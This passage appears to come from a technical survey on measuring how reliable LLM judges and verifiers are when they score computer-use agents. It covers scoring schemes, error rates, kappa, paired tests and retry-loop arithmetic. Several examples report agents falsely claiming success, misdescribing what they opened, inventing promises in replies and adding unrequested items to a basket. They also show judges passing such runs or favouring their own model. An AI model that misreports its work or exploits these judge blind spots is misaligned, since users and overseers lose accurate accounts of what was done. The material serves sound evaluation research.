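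The verifier also penalises an agent for searching too little. An agent fails if it names the top hockey team in a conference after checking only one of the two divisions, even if its answer fits everything it saw. But an agent that finds no booking button anywhere on a site may reasonably report that the site offers no online booking.

### Process and outcome

The Universal Verifier gives each run two scores. The *outcome score* is 1 if a reasonable user would consider the task done and 0 otherwise. Rosset and colleagues assume that such a user would forgive an agent for rounding $5.95 to $6, but not for buying an unwanted warranty.

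The *process score* measures how well the agent worked, given the conditions it met. Each criterion carries a maximum number of points, and the score is

process score = Σ points earned / Σ maximum points,

where both sums run over the applicable criteria only. The verifier does not deduct points for obstacles outside the agent's control, such as a sold-out product or a login page for which the agent has no password, provided the agent reports them clearly. It does deduct points for choosing the wrong product, making up facts or giving up after one failed attempt.

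Suppose a user asks an agent to buy the cheapest pack of organic blueberries from an online grocer, or ordinary blueberries if the grocer has no organic ones. The agent finds the right pack but misreports its price. It puts the pack in the basket, but the site then requires a login that the user never supplied. The agent stops and reports the problem.

| Criterion | Maximum | Earned | What happened |
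|---|---|---|---|
| Find the cheapest organic pack and report its price | 4 | 3 | Right pack, wrong price |
| If there are no organic packs, choose ordinary ones | 3 | – | Does not apply |
| Put one pack in the basket | 2 | 2 | Done |
| Complete the purchase | 3 | 3 | Blocked by the site and reported |

The process score is (3 + 2 + 3) / (4 + 2 + 3) = 8/9, or about 0.89. Rosset and colleagues use 0.8 as the pass mark when they need a yes or no, so the process passes. It would have failed if the program had counted the second criterion as a zero (8/12, or 0.67) or had instead given no points for the blocked purchase (5/9, or 0.56). The outcome score is 0, because the user has no blueberries.

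For a self-correcting agent, the two scores together are more useful than either alone. Given only the failed outcome, this agent would return to the same login page. If the process score is also high, that suggests the agent should ask the user for a password instead.

A separate pass looks for side effects, since no rubric can list in advance everything an agent might do wrong. In one run, the user wanted to compare shipping times for a coolant sensor at two shops, and the agent added the sensor to a shopping basket. A run with a side effect like this usually fails on outcome but loses only part of its process score. Finally, the verifier locates each failure in the run and assigns it one of 24 codes.

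The Universal Verifier, unlike WebJudge, reads the agent's final reply. In one run, an agent found the right page of New York transit maps and extracted the names of the Brooklyn maps, but never gave the user the list. A human annotator initially judged the run nearly correct and noticed the omission only after reading the verifier's reasoning.

For a run with 47 screenshots and three criteria, the pipeline made about 65 model calls, 47 of them to rate screenshots. It can also run several copies of the last few stages in parallel, then use the median process score and decide the outcome by majority vote.

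### Steps and subgoals in long runs

Longer tasks make partial credit more useful. If an agent fails at the last of nine stages, a check of the final state gives it zero, the same score as an agent that failed at the first. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) breaks 305 desktop tasks into 2,814 subgoals, most of which the agent can reach only after completing the ones before. One task requires a spreadsheet, a report that refers to it, and a slide that reuses its chart. The runs in the human-labelled data average 55 steps, and the longest has 149.

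Annotators gave every step four labels: which subgoal it targets, whether that subgoal is feasible in the current environment, whether the step makes progress on it, and whether the step completes it. Progress requires a visible change, so rechecking finished work does not count. Only the step that first achieves a subgoal counts as completing it.

The researchers first used a separate call to the judge for each pair of step and subgoal, which could require thousands of calls for a trajectory with hundreds of steps and tens of subgoals. They then made one call per step and told the judge which subgoals the earlier steps had targeted. This required fewer calls, but they had to run in sequence. The final version sends the whole trajectory, with up to hundreds of screenshots, in one request for all the labels. Only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models accepted requests of that size.

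The table compares the largest of these models, at its highest reasoning setting, with a second human annotator. The step scores are macro-F1, which ranges from 0 to 100 and weights each label equally, so a judge can't score well by always choosing the more common label. Each score covers only the steps where the judge got the preceding label right.

| Label | GPT-5.6 Sol | Second human |
|---|---|---|
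| Subgoal targeted | 97.0 | 98.4 |
| Feasible | 61.9 | 91.6 |
| Progress | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Completed | 94.3 | 97.6 |

Over whole runs, the judge correctly decided whether the agent had completed a subgoal in 94.1 percent of cases, against 95.6 percent for the human. This accuracy is good enough for giving partial credit. Judging progress is harder, partly because the question is less clear. For example, a step that adds a feature to a program and also introduces a bug could reasonably get either label.

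The low score for feasibility matters more, because the Universal Verifier's process score depends on much the same judgement. To avoid penalising an agent for a purchase that the site prevented, the verifier must distinguish that case from one where the agent missed a button. More reasoning did not help. Annotators labelled 15.3 percent of steps infeasible, while GPT-5.6 Sol labelled 9.7 percent infeasible with no reasoning and 5.1 percent at its highest reasoning setting. A judge with this bias would tend to penalise the agent for obstacles it could not remove, and a retry loop would keep sending the agent back to them.

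The OSWorld-Pro results also weaken one argument for selecting screenshots. Rosset and colleagues argue that putting many screenshots in one prompt makes the relevant details hard for the model to find. The OSWorld-Pro judge had to find them in a single long request, and it still came close to human agreement on completion. However, Wang, Zhang and colleagues did not compare it with a judge that selects its evidence, and their questions concern visible milestones rather than small errors in the agent's claims.

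### Does elaborate design pay?

On MobileJudgeBench, purpose-built judges were mostly no more accurate than a simple one. Wang and colleagues ran a simple judge and five purpose-built ones on each of five models. The simple judge was the most accurate on three of the models and within 1.2 points of the best on the other two. In 25 head-to-head comparisons, it was significantly more accurate in 15 and significantly less accurate in none. WebJudge, run with GPT-5-mini, scored 3.1 points below the simple judge and used 20 times as many tokens.

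Their claim that the underlying model matters most among competitive methods depends on excluding the two weakest methods, both from A3. Across all 30 combinations, the choice of method explained 49 percent of the variation in accuracy and the choice of model 21 percent. Without those two methods, the shares were 11 and 49 percent. They chose which methods to exclude by looking at the results, and they present the second calculation only as a sensitivity check. A bad method can evidently lower accuracy by more than a good model can raise it, but among reasonable methods, choosing a better model probably helps more than choosing a better method.

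Rosset and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They switched WebJudge and the judge from WebVoyager, an earlier web benchmark, to GPT-5.2, which their own verifier uses. They describe the improvement as modest and attribute their verifier's lead to its architecture. Some of their other results allow a comparison at each model. The figures are Cohen's kappa for outcome verdicts on 140 trajectories, where 1 is perfect agreement with the human labels and 0 is chance agreement.

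| Underlying model | Universal Verifier | WebJudge | WebVoyager's judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | – | 0.31 |
| o4-mini | 0.59 | 0.44 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.64 to 0.68 | 0.33 | 0.43 |

The Universal Verifier leads in every row, so a stronger model can't fully explain its advantage. But the choice of model also matters within the verifier, whose kappa ranged from 0.53 with GPT-4o to 0.72 with o3 and GPT-5. The "modest" effect of a newer model is an average of very different results. The newer model made WebJudge worse on these trajectories, but on a second set it raised the accuracy of WebVoyager's judge from 48 to 74 percent.

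The verifier's lead may be overstated. Rosset and colleagues developed it on the same 140 trajectories, and their in-house annotators followed the guidelines built into its prompts. Outside annotators labelled a second set of 106 trajectories. On that set the verifier's kappa was 0.58, against 0.36 for WebVoyager's judge and 0.31 for WebJudge, all with GPT-5.2. But the annotators gave those labels after reading the verifier's verdicts and reasoning. The verifier's kappa was only 0.39 against the labels they gave beforehand, and Rosset and colleagues do not report the older judges' scores on those labels. The later labels may well be more accurate, since in 31 of the 34 outcome judgements that changed, the annotators recognised a failure that the verifier had identified, but they still favour the verifier because the annotators had just read its output.

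The two studies also measure different things. MobileJudgeBench uses fairly short phone tasks, and Wang and colleagues report accuracy on a nearly even mix of successes and failures. WebJudge's 87.6 percent accuracy on that benchmark corresponds to a kappa of about 0.75, compared with 0.26 to 0.44 on the two web sets. Differences in scores between the studies may therefore have more to do with the trajectories and labels than with the judges.

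The definitions of success differ too. Under the simple judge's prompt, extra actions after the goal is reached don't spoil a success unless they undo it. Under Rosset and colleagues' guidelines, an unrequested item in the basket is a failure. When they reviewed 30 runs that AgentRewardBench's annotators had labelled successful, they rejected 8. Much of the Universal Verifier is designed to catch small false claims and side effects, and those parts aren't worth running on a benchmark where such errors are rare or don't count.

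Nobody has yet compared the simple judge directly with the Universal Verifier. The most similar judge that Rosset and colleagues tested is WebVoyager's, but it does not receive the agent's actions. A fair test would run both judges on the same model and the same trajectories, including long web runs that neither team used for development. Both prompts would contain the same definition of success, and human annotators would apply that definition without seeing either judge's output. The budgets should also match, because the simple judge could be run many times, and its verdicts put to a vote, within the verifier's 65 calls. Removing the verifier's parts one at a time would then show which are worth keeping. Rosset and colleagues informally estimate that better rubrics accounted for about half of their gains, so a simple judge with a carefully written rubric might capture much of the benefit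 with far fewer calls.

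## Measuring how reliable the evaluator is

After choosing an evaluator, a builder still has to measure how often it errs on the agent it will score. Published accuracy figures are a poor substitute because they come from other agents and tasks. The test requires a lot of human labelling and some simple arithmetic, and the method is the same for hand-written rules and language models.

### A test procedure

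1. Draw trajectories at random from the agent in use, on the tasks it will face, before the evaluator has filtered them.
2. Write down what counts as success. At least two people then label each trajectory separately, without seeing the evaluator's verdicts.
3. Record how often the annotators agree, then settle the disagreements by discussion or with a third annotator. The settled verdicts are the reference labels.
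4. Run the evaluator on the same trajectories and compute its false-pass rate and its false-fail rate.
5. Compute a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, and compare the evaluator's agreement with the labels to the annotators' agreement with each other.

In *ANCHOR*, Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2026) generated training data for desktop agents and used a language model as a verifier to discard failed runs. Annotators who could not see the verifier's verdicts then checked 100 of the remaining runs and agreed with it on 87. Wei and colleagues call this 87 percent accuracy, but a sample of accepted runs can show only precision (here with a 95 percent interval of 79.0 to 92.2 percent), not how many good runs the verifier discarded.

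Only the failed trajectories in the sample count toward the false-pass rate, and only the successful ones count toward the false-fail rate. If an evaluator accepts 8 of 100 failures, the 95 percent interval for its false-pass rate runs from about 4 to 15 percent. One judge that Mohammadi tested rejected none of 100 correct runs, which is still compatible with a false-fail rate of up to 3.6 percent. Measuring the false-fail rate for a weak agent takes a large sample, because an agent that succeeds on one task in ten produces only about 20 successes in 200 runs.

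An LLM judge can also return different verdicts on the same trajectory. When Wang and colleagues ran their simple judge three times on 100 trajectories, the verdict changed on 6 of them with GPT-5-mini and on 4 with Gemini 3 Flash. A difference of a point or two between judges may therefore be noise.

### Correcting agreement for chance

Raw agreement is misleading when one outcome is rare, which is how a judge could have reached about 86 percent on Pan and colleagues' WebArena runs by rejecting everything. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

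κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each gave passes at their usual rate, regardless of the trajectory. In the invented table of 100 trajectories near the start, 40 succeeded, the evaluator accepted 48, and its verdict matched the label on 84. By chance, both would be a pass in 0.40 × 0.48 = 0.192 of cases and both a fail in 0.60 × 0.52 = 0.312, for a total of 0.504. Kappa is then (0.84 − 0.504) / (1 − 0.504), or about 0.68. The judge that rejects everything gets a kappa of 0.

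Kappa still depends on the mix of successes and failures. The Universal Verifier agreed with the labels on 81 percent of Rosset and colleagues' in-house trajectories, with a kappa of 0.64. On the trajectories with outside labels, agreement was higher, at 88 percent, but kappa was lower, at 0.58. Few runs in that set succeeded, so chance agreement was high. A report should therefore give kappa alongside the two error rates and the agent's success rate.

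Agreement between annotators shows how well defined the task is. Nine graduate students labelled Wang and colleagues' phone trajectories, with two to four people on each, and agreed in 88.4 percent of pairwise comparisons. Lù and colleagues report 89.3 percent for their web trajectories, but they measured it on only one agent and one benchmark. An evaluator that matches the settled labels 90 percent of the time has not necessarily outperformed people, because settled labels contain fewer mistakes than any one annotator's.

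### Correcting an observed pass rate

On the trajectories with outside labels, the Universal Verifier had a false-pass rate of 8 percent and a false-fail rate of 31 percent. Suppose those rates hold for agents of different ability, each attempting 1,000 tasks:

| Agent's success rate | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Precision | Observed pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 138 | 64 | 68% | 20.2% |
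| 50% | 345 | 40 | 90% | 38.5% |
| 80% | 552 | 16 | 97% | 56.8% |

Precision changes with the agent's success rate, as in the invented example near the start. The observed pass rate can also be misleading. It is almost exactly right for the weakest agent, but only because the 64 false passes happen to offset the 62 false fails, while the strongest agent appears to succeed on little more than half its tasks.

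When the error rates are known, the builder can correct the pass rate. Let *s* be the true success rate, *p* the false-pass rate, *f* the false-fail rate and *a* the share of runs the evaluator accepts. Then a = s(1 − f) + (1 − s)p, and solving for *s* gives

s = (a − p) / (1 − f − p).

For the strongest agent, the corrected rate is (0.568 − 0.08) / 0.61 = 0.80, which is the correct value. Dividing by 0.61 also magnifies sampling error in the pass rate by a factor of about 1.6. If the two error rates add to 1, the denominator is zero and the pass rate carries no information about success. The method corrects only the average pass rate and cannot identify which accepted runs failed.

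### Web agents in early 2025

Lù and colleagues ran 12 judges on the AgentRewardBench trajectories, and none had a precision above 70 percent. The most precise, at 69.8 percent, was a simple judge built on GPT-4o that read the agent's steps and a text outline of the final page. It accepted 83.1 percent of the real successes. The least precise, at 52.5 percent, was NNetNav, which summarises the changes between pages and rates the run from 1 to 5. Lù and colleagues concluded that judges were not yet a reliable way to assess agents or select training data.

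These judges ran on models that are now very old, but the 70 percent figure also depends on how often the agents succeeded. Rosset and colleagues counted only 356 successes in the 1,302 runs, or 27 percent. At that success rate, the best judge's precision means that it passed about 14 percent of the failed runs.

The agents ran out of steps in 707 of the trajectories, and 94 percent of those were failures. A crude baseline that accepts every run in which the agent stopped on its own would have a precision of 52 percent and accept 88 percent of the successes, which is about as good as NNetNav.

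The judges also distorted comparisons between agents. On WebArena, the GPT-4o judge put the GPT-4o agent's success rate at 50.0 percent and the Qwen2.5-VL agent's at 52.6 percent. This ranked the two agents in the wrong order, as the benchmark's hand-written rules had. A judge's accuracy on secondary questions should be tested separately. When Lù and colleagues asked a GPT-4o mini judge to report side effects, only about 7 percent of its reports were correct.

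### Phone agents in 2026

Wang and colleagues tested 30 judges on MobileJudgeBench, combining six designs with five models. The judges' accuracy ranged from 76.4 to 90.9 percent. The most accurate was the simple judge on Gemini 3 Flash, which had a precision of 87.6 percent.

That figure is hard to compare with the 70 percent on AgentRewardBench because 53 percent of the phone runs succeeded, about twice the share on AgentRewardBench. The best phone judge's figures imply that it passes about 15 percent of failed runs and rejects about 4 percent of successful ones. On a set where 27 percent of runs succeed, the same error rates would give a precision of about 70 percent. Compared with the best AgentRewardBench judge, the phone judge rejects a far smaller share of successful runs (4 percent against 17) but accepts about the same share of failed ones. The tasks differ too much for this comparison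 to measure progress, but it shows that little can be inferred from two precision figures alone.

Wang and colleagues also tested which measure of a judge predicts whether it will rank agents correctly. For each of the 30 judges, they ranked 24 pairings of agent and benchmark by the success rate the judge gave them, then compared this ranking with the one from human labels. Judges with higher accuracy produced better rankings (a rank correlation of 0.89), but precision was uncorrelated with ranking quality (0.00). One judge built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a precision of 91.1 percent but accepted only 66.9 percent of the successes, and its ranking correlated with the human one at 0.69. A lenient judge built on Qwen2.5-VL had a precision of only 73.3 percent, but its ranking correlated at 0.92. A strict judge can reject one agent's successes much more often than another's, and precision doesn't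 measure those rejections.

One way to test whether a good judge stays good on unfamiliar tasks is to pick the most accurate judge on five of the six source benchmarks and try it on the sixth. Judges picked this way ranked between first and ninth of 30, on average 2.2 points below the best judge on the sixth benchmark. A builder can therefore reasonably use published results to draw up a shortlist, then test those judges on the agent in use.

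### The Universal Verifier and its rivals

Rosset and colleagues call their combined in-house and outside sets CUAVerifierBench. All the trajectories come from Fara-7B, a small web agent. The table gives the outcome error rates.

| Evaluator and model | False pass, in-house set | False fail, in-house set | False pass, outside set | False fail, outside set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
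| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebVoyager's judge, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

With their original models, the older judges accepted between 22 and 60 percent of failed runs. Moving them to GPT-5.2 reduced false passes but increased false fails, which means that much of the change came from stricter judging. The Universal Verifier has by far the fewest false passes, but it rejected the most successful runs on the outside set. Its false-pass rate of 1 percent is based on only about 59 failed runs, so the true rate on similar runs could be several times higher.

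Rosset and colleagues then used the verifier to rescore agents on three benchmarks that come with judges of their own:

| Benchmark | Agent | Success rate, benchmark's judge | Success rate, Universal Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | Fara-7B | 74.6% | 37.9% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5 | 90.6% | 71.0% |
| Online-Mind2Web | Fara-7B | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Online-Mind2Web | GPT-5 | 62.0% | 48.6% |
| WebTailBench | Fara-7B | 39.6% | 23.2% |
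| WebTailBench | GPT-5 | 62.5% | 39.9% |

Some of the benchmarks' figures are probably too high, especially WebVoyager's, because its judge accepts so many failures. The verifier's own figures are also inaccurate, since it rejects many successes, and its measured error rates are not enough to correct them. Its false-fail rate on Fara-7B's runs was 31 percent. At that rate, it would accept at most 69 percent of an agent's runs, even if every one succeeded, yet it accepted 71 percent of GPT-5's runs on WebVoyager. Its false-fail rate must have been lower on those runs, so the test should use trajectories from the agent in use.

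### When the labels are in doubt

All of these rates assume that the reference labels are right, but Rosset and colleagues rejected 8 of 30 AgentRewardBench runs that had been labeled successful. In one, the agent had to open the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it opened one with a phone screenshot. The reviewer applied their definition of success to a sample of the better runs, so 8 in 30 is not an error rate for the whole benchmark. If many of the benchmark's success labels are too generous, though, the judges' precision was even lower than reported.

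A different problem with the outside labels in CUAVerifierBench is that the annotators gave their final labels after reading the Universal Verifier's verdict and reasoning. The verifier's false-fail rate was 62 percent against their initial labels and 35 percent against their final ones, while its false-pass rate hardly changed (5 and 4 percent). These figures imply that the annotators judged about 28 percent of the runs successful at first and about 16 percent afterwards.

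On the first labels, which annotators made independently of the verifier, the verifier agreed with them less (kappa 0.39) than they agreed with each other (0.57). On the later labels, the verifier's kappa was 0.58 and the annotators' was 0.53. Rosset and colleagues' claim that the verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other is therefore true only of the later labels.

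The annotators may have corrected real oversights. One had approved a run that searched for the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 meeting several conditions, because the agent had set the right filters, but the verifier identified a cheaper car in the same search results. Another had accepted a run's list of services at a UPS pickup point as plausible, although none of them appeared in any screenshot. The changes could also reflect *anchoring*, the tendency to adjust one's judgement towards an opinion one has just seen. Of the 34 outcome judgements that changed, 33 moved towards the verifier's verdict, and the experiment had no control for this effect. A control group could read wrong verdicts with equally detailed reasoning. If those annotators changed their labels just as readily, the later labels would deserve little trust.

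When the verifier rescored Fara-7B on Online-Mind2Web, it gave a success rate of 15.8 percent. The correction formula raises this to about 33 percent with the error rates from the first labels, but only to about 19 percent with those from the later ones. The benchmark's own judge gave 32.2 percent, close to the first estimate, so whether it overstated the agent's success depends on which set of labels is right.

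### Paired discrimination

A judge can reject a faulty run for a reason unrelated to the fault. Mohammadi tests for this at the simulated refund desk, where every faulty run has a matching clean run that differs by one edit. Mohammadi counts a fault as the positive case, so "recall" is the share of faulty runs the judge rejects, or one minus the false-pass rate, and a "false alarm" is a false fail.

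*Paired discrimination* is the share of faulty runs that the judge rejects minus the share of their matching clean runs that it rejects. It corresponds to the denominator of the correction formula, 1 − p − f, but is measured on matched runs. The score is 1 if the judge rejects every faulty run and no clean ones, and 0 if its verdicts don't depend on the faults.

Mohammadi first gave Qwen2.5 14B only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. Four of the six fault types, such as skipping the eligibility check, leave the reply unchanged, so this judge could not detect them. It still rejected 34 to 76 percent of these runs, depending on the fault type, but it rejected the matching clean runs exactly as often, so its paired discrimination was zero.

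Rejection rates varied from 34 to 76 percent across fault types because the faults occurred in different kinds of case. Among clean runs, the judge rejected 13 of 17 full-price refunds but none of the 50 escalations for expired windows, non-refundable items and orders belonging to someone else. The two fault types with the highest rejection rates occur only in refund cases, which the judge tended to reject even without a fault. When Mohammadi reran the same prompt on a newer version of the software that serves the model, the rates ranged from 20 to 26 percent, and paired discrimination was still zero. The first set of rejection rates, taken alone, would have wrongly suggested that the judge could detect some of the faults.

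Mohammadi then showed the same model every step and told it to check each one. The model rejected all 200 of these faulty runs and none of the 100 clean ones. Both the extra information and the instruction contributed to this result. When the model saw every step but had to judge only the reply, its paired discrimination on these faults fell from 1.00 to 0.69.

The step-checking judge was much worse at detecting invented promises, which many builders would most want a language model to catch. Its paired discrimination on them was 0.18, against 0.16 for the judge that saw only the reply. Of the four sentences Mohammadi used, the step-checking judge caught the one about a voucher all 8 times and the other three only once in 42 runs combined. In one case, the reply claimed that the agent had cancelled a subscription that appears nowhere in the run. The judge found that all six steps followed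 the procedure and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92. In some explanations, the judge mentioned the invented sentence and accepted it. A builder who adds a judge to catch faults that the rules cannot detect should test it on such sentences.

A high detection rate alone is weak evidence that an evaluator is reliable, because an evaluator can reach it by rejecting almost every run. With the step-checking prompt, a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, rejected 397 of 400 runs, including all 100 clean ones. Its detection rate was therefore 99 percent, but its paired discrimination was about zero.

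Planted faults may be easier to detect than natural ones. The step-checking judge rejected 44 of 50 runs in which Mohammadi had made the agent stop early. When Qwen2.5 14B handled 60 cases itself, the rules and the outcome check found 13 runs that had stopped too early, and the judge rejected only 6 of them. In the other 7, the agent looked up the order and then wrote a reply that implied the case was resolved. Matched pairs are an easy way to expose a judge that is guessing, but they don't replace labelled runs from the real agent.

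### Errors that recur

Many of a judge's errors follow a pattern, so they don't cancel out over many runs the way random errors partly would. Wang and colleagues looked for cases that at least four of five purpose-built judge designs got wrong on the same model. They found 48 with GPT-5-mini, of which 30 were false fails, and 78 with Qwen2.5-VL, of which 71 were false passes. In these cases, the same designs were mostly too strict with GPT-5-mini and too lenient with Qwen2.5-VL.

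The most common cause with GPT-5-mini, accounting for 12 of the 48 cases, was *last-frame anchoring*, in which the judge relies on the final screenshot and overlooks a goal reached earlier. In another 7, the agent had changed something that no screenshot showed. For example, one agent added songs to a music player's queue through a menu but never opened the queue, so no screenshot showed them there. Giving the judge more screenshots can reduce the first kind of error, but avoiding the second requires checking the phone itself.

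Qwen2.5-VL most often ignored a constraint or accepted part of a task as the whole, with 27 cases of each. For instance, it may pass an agent that was asked to find the nearest car park but picked another one. Lù and colleagues describe a judge that accepted part of a web shopping task. The user asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent put the right cereal in the basket and stopped, but the judge wrote that the agent had purchased it. Both GPT-5-mini and Qwen2.5-VL also accepted screens that only resembled the goal, in 8 and 17 cases respectively.

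Judges also tend to treat the agent's own account as accurate. In another of Lù and colleagues' examples, an agent repeatedly failed to apply a search filter, then wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim and passed the run. Another agent had to open the product in the second row and second column, but it opened one in the first row and described it as the right one. That judge was not given the screenshots, so it had little evidence to check the description against. An agent's written reasoning can help a judge follow a run, but the builder should check that false claims in it don't lead to false passes.

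Judges may also favour longer trajectories. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) defines this *trajectory-length bias* and describes a test that adds redundant repeated steps to a good trajectory and counts how often the judge prefers the padded version. KC reports results only for written answers, where a small Qwen model preferred the padded version in 7.5 percent of English comparisons and 25 percent of Hindi ones, with ten reference answers per language. It is still unknown whether judges of agent trajectories share the bias, but the test is easy to run.

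KC also presented each pair of answers in both orders. In English, the model gave the same verdict both times for only 63 percent of the pairs. A program that asks a judge which of two attempts is better should therefore ask twice, reversing the order the second time.

*Self-preference*, a judge's leniency towards its own model's work, would be a particular danger for an agent that judges itself. In Wang and colleagues' data, judges on GPT-5-mini accepted 23.3 percent of the GPT-5-mini agent's failed runs and only 8.7 percent of the other agents' failures. Judges on other models also accepted the GPT-5-mini agent's failures more often, presumably because those failures are harder to spot. After subtracting that difference, Wang and colleagues found an excess of only 2.1 points, with an interval from −3.4 to +7.8. Judges on Qwen2.5-VL were 8.8 points harsher on their own family's failures.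 Overall, there was no systematic leniency. The exception was the simple judge on GPT-5-mini, with an excess of 11.0 points and an interval from 0.8 to 21.0. This estimate rests on 56 failed runs and is one of several comparisons, so it may be chance, but it is a good reason to check for self-preference when the agent and the judge share a model.

### Choosing an operating point

The votes of Wang and colleagues' six judge designs, all run on GPT-5-mini, show how the best setting depends on the agent. The first two columns of figures are theirs (recall here is the share of real successes accepted). The last two are approximate values calculated from the first two.

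| Votes needed to accept | Precision | Recall | False-pass rate | Precision if the agent succeeds 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 6 | 90.0% | 93.3% | 12% | 67% |
| 4 of 6 | 92.6% | 84.1% | 8% | 74% |
| 5 of 6 | 95.1% | 67.4% | 4% | 81% |

On the phone runs, about half of which succeeded, requiring five votes instead of three raises precision by 5 points but loses more than a quarter of the successes. For an agent that succeeds on a fifth of its tasks, the same loss comes with a 14-point gain in precision. Requiring more votes therefore helps more with a weak agent, as long as the builder can tolerate discarding good runs.

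Taking a majority vote helps only when the individual verdicts are wrong in different cases. Mohammadi ran the step-checking judge three times on each trajectory and took the majority verdict, which tripled the cost and brought no measurable gain. Of the 42 invented promises that the majority missed, all three runs missed 32.

The right number of votes also depends on the model. Requiring five of six votes with Qwen2.5-VL still lets through about 15 percent of the failures, which is more than requiring three votes lets through with GPT-5-mini. The builder has to choose the threshold using labelled runs scored by the model in use, and should hold back some of those runs to measure the error rates at that threshold.

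## What wrong verdicts cost in a retry loop

In a retry loop, a false pass ends the work too early, and a false fail sends the agent back to redo a task it has already completed. Researchers disagree about which does more harm.

Shinn and colleagues prefer false fails to false passes for an agent that writes code and checks it against its own tests. If a correct program fails a faulty test, the agent may realize while reflecting that the test is wrong and leave the program alone. If a wrong program passes the tests, the agent submits it with no chance to repair it.

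Pan and colleagues concluded the opposite after running Reflexion on web tasks with language models as evaluators. In a study they call preliminary, an agent that had to repeat a task it had already completed nearly always failed the second time. They argue that a false pass only loses the chance to retry, so it leaves the agent no worse off than without a loop.

Both views can be right, because the harm from each error depends on how likely a retry is to succeed. Suppose a retry succeeds with probability *q* after a wrong first attempt and with probability *s* after a correct one. A false pass then loses a success with probability *q*, because it prevents a retry that might have worked. A false fail loses one with probability 1 − *s*, because it discards a correct attempt and the retry may fail. False fails are therefore worse whenever 1 − *s* is larger than *q*. For a coding agent that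 can resubmit the same program, *s* may be close to 1, and a false fail wastes little except compute. For Pan and colleagues' web agent, *s* was apparently close to 0, and nearly every false fail turned a success into a failure.

A coding agent doesn't automatically have a high *s*, though. In one experiment on 50 hard Rust programming problems, Shinn and colleagues removed the tests, so the agent could no longer stop early and had to keep revising its program. Accuracy fell from 60 to 52 percent, which they attributed to harmful edits. The difference is only four problems, but it suggests that an agent needs some evidence that its program is right before it will leave the program alone.

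*s* might be low because, after a false fail, the agent reads a reflection on an error that never happened and may abandon the approach that worked. The environment may also have changed. Reflexion resets its simulator between trials, but an agent that buys from a real shop or sends a real email has no such reset. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) studies tool calls that fail without showing whether the action took effect. Agents that simply retried often repeated actions that had already succeeded. A wrapper that checked the external state before allowing a retry reduced the problem, but it could still make mistakes when the state it read was outdated or incomplete.

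Comparing *q* with 1 − *s* counts only completed tasks, but a false pass also gives the user a wrong result labelled as a success. If that is worse than an admitted failure, as it would be for a payment or a security fix, the case for Shinn and colleagues' preference is stronger.

### The effect of one retry

The total effect of a retry also depends on how many successes and failures the agent produces. The calculation below is an illustration with invented rates, not a finding from any of the studies. It assumes that the agent retries at most once, that the retry always replaces the first attempt, and that the same rates apply to every task.

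Let *p* now stand for the chance that the first attempt succeeds, *a* for the evaluator's false-pass rate and *b* for its false-fail rate. There are four possible paths:

| First attempt | Verdict | How often | Chance that the final result is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Pass | p(1 − b) | 1 |
| Right | Fail | pb | s |
| Wrong | Pass | (1 − p)a | 0 |
| Wrong | Fail | (1 − p)(1 − a) | q |

Multiplying the last two columns, adding up the rows and subtracting the original success rate *p* gives

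gain = (1 − p)(1 − a)q − pb(1 − s).

The first term is the share of tasks that the retry repairs, and the second is the share that it spoils. Suppose both error rates are 20 percent and a retry fixes 30 percent of wrong attempts (a = b = 0.2, q = 0.3). Per 100 tasks, three agents would fare as follows:

| First-attempt success (p) | Repeated success (s) | Repaired | Spoiled | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
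| 0.6 | 0.7 | 9.6 | 3.6 | +6.0 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 9.6 | 10.8 | −1.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 2.4 | 5.4 | −3.0 |

The first two agents differ only in how well they repeat a success, but the loop helps the first and slightly harms the second. The agent in the last row differs from the first only in being better at the task, so it has 10 failures to repair instead of 40, and 90 successes that the evaluator could wrongly fail instead of 60. A builder who tests a retry loop, keeps it, and later upgrades the agent's model could therefore end up with a loop that lowers the success rate, even though the evaluator is as accurate as before.

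With the rates in the first row, the loop stops helping once the agent succeeds on 80 percent of first attempts. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, expresses the general condition with two rates that are easier to observe: the share of wrong answers that a second step corrects, here (1 − a)q, and the share of right answers that it corrupts, here b(1 − s). The step helps only if the correction rate exceeds the corruption rate multiplied by p / (1 − p). The multiplier is 3 for an agent that succeeds 75 percent of the time and 19 for one that succeeds 95 percent of the time.

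The other rates would probably change as an agent improved. A more capable agent should repeat its successes more reliably, but its remaining failures may be harder to fix. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors. In its data, calculation mistakes, which a model can often catch on a second look, made up 62 percent of GPT-3.5's errors and 22 percent of DeepSeek's. This hypothesis is based on models that are now old and may not hold for current ones.

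In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026), a verifier checked the finished work of customer-service agents. On retail tasks it rejected 83 of 137 failures and 16 of 92 successes. By the formula, if every rejection had led to one retry, the loop would have repaired 83*q* tasks and spoiled 16(1 − *s*). Even if every retry of a success had failed, fixing a fifth of the rejected failures would have been enough to break even. On a smaller set of airline tasks, the verifier rejected 25 of 41 failures and 7 of 17 successes, so in the same worst case the agent would have had to fix 28 percent of the rejected failures to break even.

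A builder can measure *q* and *s* with little extra work by reusing the labelled runs from testing the evaluator. The builder can tell the agent that every run failed, whatever its label, let it reflect and retry, and count the successes separately for each label.

### Keeping the better attempt

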